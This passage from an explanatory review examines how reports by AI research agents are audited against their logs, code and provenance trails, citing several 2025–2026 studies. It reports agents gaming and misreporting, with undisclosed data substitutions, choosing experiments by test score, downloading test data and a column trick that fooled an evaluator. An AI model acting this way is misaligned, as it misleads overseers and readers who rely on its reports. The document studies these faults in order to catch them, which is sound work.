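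Software can make the search easier. *LEDGER* (2026) describes an agent that groups the entries of a raw transcript into a graph, so a reviewer can start from a claim or a changed file. The links are the agent's interpretation, and *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) notes that LEDGER treats the graph as an aid to auditing, not a source of truth.

### Four tests on an invented task

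*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory for four faults. The researchers invented a task so that the models could not have seen it in training. The systems had to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

To test for poor benchmark choice, the team gave each system a list of 20 datasets of varying difficulty, randomly named and ordered, and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest group when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, and 18% when it could not.

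**Data leakage.** The team flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. With 20% flipped, even a method that learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80%, so a much higher score suggests the method accessed the test labels. Neither system had done so, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs, after using a sample of the data or making up its own. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs, and neither paper disclosed them.

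To test for metric misuse, the team supplied two equally valid versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to those with many colours. They then corrupted labels so that one version gave a lower score. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 consistently reported the higher score. When the shape version came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported it alone in all 20 runs. When the colour version came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 often replaced both with a measure of its own choice.

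**Selective reporting.** Each system generates several candidate experiments and picks one to pursue or report. The team gave it five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, then reversed only the test scores. A system that ignored test scores would have kept its choice. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the best candidate in 82% of trials and never picked the worst. Afterward, it picked the same top candidate in 31.5% of trials and the formerly worst one, which now had the best test score, in 49%. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less. Choosing by test score inflates the reported result, because the winning score partly reflects how well the candidate happened to suit the test set.

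Both systems date from before 2026, and The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, which newer models have long surpassed. But a better model does not necessarily remove these faults. Meng and colleagues ran The AI Scientist v2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four of the 12 papers whose scores they checked still reported a number from the wrong stage of the work, as in the Prism example. Some newer scaffolds keep the test set out of the agent's workspace, which addresses selection by test score more directly.

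### What logs and code add

Luo and colleagues also asked how well an auditor could detect these faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well:

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
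| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Working from the papers alone was barely better than guessing, which would give 50%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites figures of 53.7% and 81.5%, apparently from a later version of the study.

Part of the improvement may come from how the team built the test. Natural cases of leakage and metric misuse were scarce, so they planted some. They planted leakage by editing the code and logs, so the paper may have shown no sign of it. But accuracy also rose by 16.5 points for selective reporting, which both systems did without any planting.

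With logs and code, the auditor caught 78% of the faulty projects but flagged 30% of the sound ones. At those rates, if only one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. Its instructions also described the fault to look for, which an auditor of a real study would not know in advance.

### Planted errors in three agents' trails

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test with stronger auditors. The system divides research into rounds, each testing one hypothesis, and saves a checkpoint after every query. The checkpoint holds the agents' conversations, intermediate results and current report, while a version-control system keeps the code and data. A separate audit agent can search all of this without changing it.

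The team had three systems build classifiers for variable stars: DiscoveryAgent, the commercial research agent Kosmos, and an ordinary coding agent that they repeatedly prompted to continue. They took 50 claims from each final report and corrupted 25 of them, for instance by raising a score, enlarging a sample or deleting a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditor labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a detection.

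The team scored the auditors by F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really were corrupted, and recall is the share of corrupted claims that the auditor flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 25 of 50 claims are corrupted. If an auditor flags 24 of them and one sound claim, its precision and recall are both 24/25 and its F1 is 0.96. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67.

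GPT-5.6-Sol, the best auditor, averaged 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's trails and scored lower on trails from Kosmos and the coding agent. Smaller auditing models lost more accuracy on the Kosmos and coding agent trails than on DiscoveryAgent's. Without any trail, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.268 on DiscoveryAgent's claims, 0.135 on Kosmos's and 0.315 on the coding agent's. Almost all of its success therefore came from reading the trails rather than from spotting implausible wording in the claims.

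The errors that auditors missed suggest why the other systems' trails were harder to use. In one claim from Kosmos, Queen and colleagues had deliberately changed the share of stars with measurements in a certain colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true figure. To check whether DiscoveryAgent's corrupted claims were simply easier to spot, the team had other models rate each claim's difficulty without knowing which system it came from. DiscoveryAgent kept its lead among claims of similar difficulty.

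### When the whole record shares a false assumption

All these corruptions changed the report but not the research. The trail still contained the correct value, so an auditor could catch the error by finding two items that disagreed. If assumption P is false, the paper, logs and code still agree with each other, so an F1 of 0.965 is weak evidence of how often an auditor would discover that.

Deleted caveats are closer to this problem, and auditors did worse on at least one of them. The coding agent's original report had warned that the agent chose and evaluated its model on the same validation data. When the team removed the warning, all three auditors missed the change because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found a similar pattern. The best AI reviewer caught 71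 errors, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions.

Audits of DiscoveryAgent exposed two failed assumptions. One was in a project on how mutations affect proteins, where the research agent was supposed to work without the test data. An audit agent found that the research agent was using stored predictions, traced them to a download of the test data recorded in the trail, and identified the round in which this happened. The team restored the checkpoint from the end of Round 5, blocked the sources and resumed the work.

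The other failure left no such event in the trail. In a genetics project, the agent needed to identify paralogs, genes that descend from copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so every gene beginning with "CD" counted as related. The code did what the agent intended, and an auditor had to know some biology to see that the definition made no sense.

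### Mismatched claims and missing records

The main quantity in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is "claim drift", an unresolved mismatch between a claim that an agent accepts and the evidence it cites. The paper's system, XCientist, once set out to improve a traffic-forecasting model by adding corrections to its predictions, but the first program replaced the model instead. Crediting that program's results to an added correction would have been claim drift, which could have been resolved by changing the description to match the program.

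The audit checks three relations: whether the cited literature supports the idea, whether the code implements the idea, and whether the experiments support the conclusion. It labels each one supported, drifted or unverifiable. The audit claim drift rate is

CDR = (drifted + unverifiable) / all claims that need the relation

For the traffic project, records confirmed 32 of XCientist's 35 claims about its implementation and left three unverifiable, a rate of 8.6%. On the same task, 13 of EvoScientist's 16 claims were unverifiable, a rate of 81.3%, but there were no confirmed mismatches. The measure's name is therefore misleading, since a high rate may mean only that the records are incomplete.

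Across three projects, XCientist had the lowest rate in all nine comparisons. The team then had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on the 198 records that the first audit could not verify. Adding its findings to the confirmed mismatches from the first audit gives these totals:

| System | Records | Mismatches at first | Unverifiable at first | Mismatches after the wider search | Still unverifiable |
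|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCientist | 362 | 3 | 26 | 4 | 3 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 9 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 16 | 9 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 23 | 7 |

At first, XCientist and EvoScientist had almost the same share of confirmed mismatches (0.8% and 0.9%), but after the wider search the shares were 1.1% and 8.1%. Some mismatches had gone undetected because records were missing, which is a good reason to count unverifiable claims. However, most of the claims that first seemed unverifiable turned out to be supported.

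These labels are uncertain too. When people reviewed 20 selected records, they kept 14 of the automated labels and changed the other six to "supported", mostly after recovering files that the automated audit lacked. The systems also made different claims, so one may have scored better partly because its claims were easier to verify.

### Checking the manuscript against its records

An agent can run a similar audit before it releases a paper. In ARIS, the system by Yang and colleagues, the reviewing model preferably comes from a different developer than the model that does the research. The system records the reviewer's verdicts on claims in a ledger, along with the relevant results. When the manuscript is ready, a reviewer with no memory of the project compares every quantitative claim with the ledger and the raw files. It marks each claim as, for example, an exact match, acceptable rounding,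 a wrong number, a wrong configuration or missing evidence. It also checks whether the paper reports results from only the best random seed.

The researching model gives the reviewer file paths instead of a summary, which could pass on the model's misinterpretations. This is sensible, but Yang and colleagues have not tested it in a controlled experiment. Their evidence is one overnight run in which ARIS removed unsupported claims and an internal review score rose from 5.0 to 7.5 out of 10.

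ScientistOne, the research agent that Meng and colleagues built, attaches evidence to claims before it writes the paper. It drafts an outline in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to a log line, score file, citation or ablation. A program confirms that the tagged items exist and that the main score matches the selected run. Once the agent has written the paper, a verifier checks numbers against logs, citations against abstracts and descriptions of methods against experimental records. The agent then rewrites or deletes whatever fails.

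In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims matched the log line they cited, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms. But the check accepts differences of up to 5%. A paper that reported M's accuracy as 0.74 when the log had 0.71 would pass, even though that 0.03 difference is M's entire lead in the running example. Checks of comparisons need a tolerance well below the difference they are meant to confirm.

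Meng and colleagues also audited all five systems from the outside, with 15 papers each. They left one task out of the score check because its results depend on the hardware:

| System | Reported score reproduced | References that do not exist | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
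| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

The columns measure different things. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within about 3% of the true one, yet its code contained none of the three techniques the paper described. The comparison probably favours ScientistOne somewhat, because its developers chose the checks and had to adapt the other systems to the tasks. AI Scientist v2 was especially poorly suited to the tasks, which lowered its score for matching methods to code.

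### Measuring how auditable a report is

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose a standard called Auditable Autonomous Research. It requires that checking a report take far less effort than producing it, without repeating the experiments. It has four measures:

- **Provenance coverage** is the number of claims with a complete path back to their sources, divided by all claims.
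- **Provenance soundness** is the number of citations whose source really supports the claim, divided by all citations.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the number of conflicts between sources that the report discloses, divided by all such conflicts.
- **Audit effort** is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

In the paper's example, an agent is asked whether giving a language model retrieved documents makes its long answers more accurate. Only one of the agent's three claims has a complete path, so coverage is 1/3. One of its four citations supports the claim it is cited for, so soundness is 1/4. The report mentions neither of two conflicts, so transparency is 0. An agent that recorded its reasoning and disclosed the conflicts would score 1 on all three measures.

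Coverage is the easiest measure to calculate. Measuring soundness requires a model to judge whether a passage supports a claim. Measuring transparency requires someone to find all the conflicts independently, because an agent that overlooked one would also leave it out of the count. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating effort from the number of steps and sources in a claim's path. That estimate could mislead, since ten routine file conversions may take less time to check than one difficult inference.

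They also warn that a reviewing agent often sees the same evidence as the writer, so it may confirm that the report is consistent without noticing that the plan tested the wrong thing.

### Complete trails and wrong conclusions

Readers may mistake a complete trail for a valid result. A claim could score perfectly on coverage, soundness and transparency even if a premise it depends on were false. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their checks verify the integrity of the records, not scientific correctness.

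In one audited case, agents had to rearrange tables so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. DeepScientist submitted a program that scored 0.697, and the official evaluator reproduced the score. But the program had moved values into the wrong columns, and the evaluator checked only the number of rows and characters. Two of five AI judges objected, too few for the audit to record a violation. ScientistOne used the same trick in one of its runs, and one of five judges noticed.

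Documentation can also influence a reviewer even when the research hasn't changed. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) cites an experiment on an AI assistant that checks authors' answers to a conference's checklist. Rewriting the explanations made the assistant's evaluations more favourable, although the manuscripts stayed the same.

This is a reason to limit what a passed audit certifies, but thorough records still help auditors find problems. The test-data download would have been much harder to find without a trail, and anyone who read the code with the right question in mind could have seen the column trick. An audit report could separate the assumptions the auditor tested from those the auditor only found in the record. For claim C, the auditor might report that the scores reproduce but that nobody has searched D for duplicates.

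Auditors also make assumptions. The same paper describes a project to reproduce results from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The project's organisers declared one result incorrect but later withdrew that finding because their reproduction had compared running times in different units. At another conference, MLSys 2026, authors could respond to the audit agent's findings, and the agent then checked their responses.

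### Whether people audit better with these tools

Queen and colleagues generated a paper from one of DiscoveryAgent's projects, inserted 36 errors and gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to review it. Four had the paper and code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent. Those with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 of the inserted errors, compared with 0.25 for those without it.

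That difference is large for so small a study, but its cause is unclear because the researchers without the audit agent were not allowed to use any AI tools. The advantage may come from having any AI assistant, rather than from DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints. Even with the audit agent, each reviewer missed about nine in ten of the inserted errors. Of the 33 problems this group reported, 19 matched no inserted error and could be either real flaws in the paper or false alarms.

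The experiment also did not measure speed, since everyone had one hour. Rasheed and colleagues define audit effort in minutes but give no measurements from human auditors. A more informative experiment would give every reviewer the same AI assistant, give only half of them the structured trail, and record how long each claim took to verify. Some of the errors should be false assumptions that the code, logs and paper all share, because a tidy trail is least likely to reveal them.
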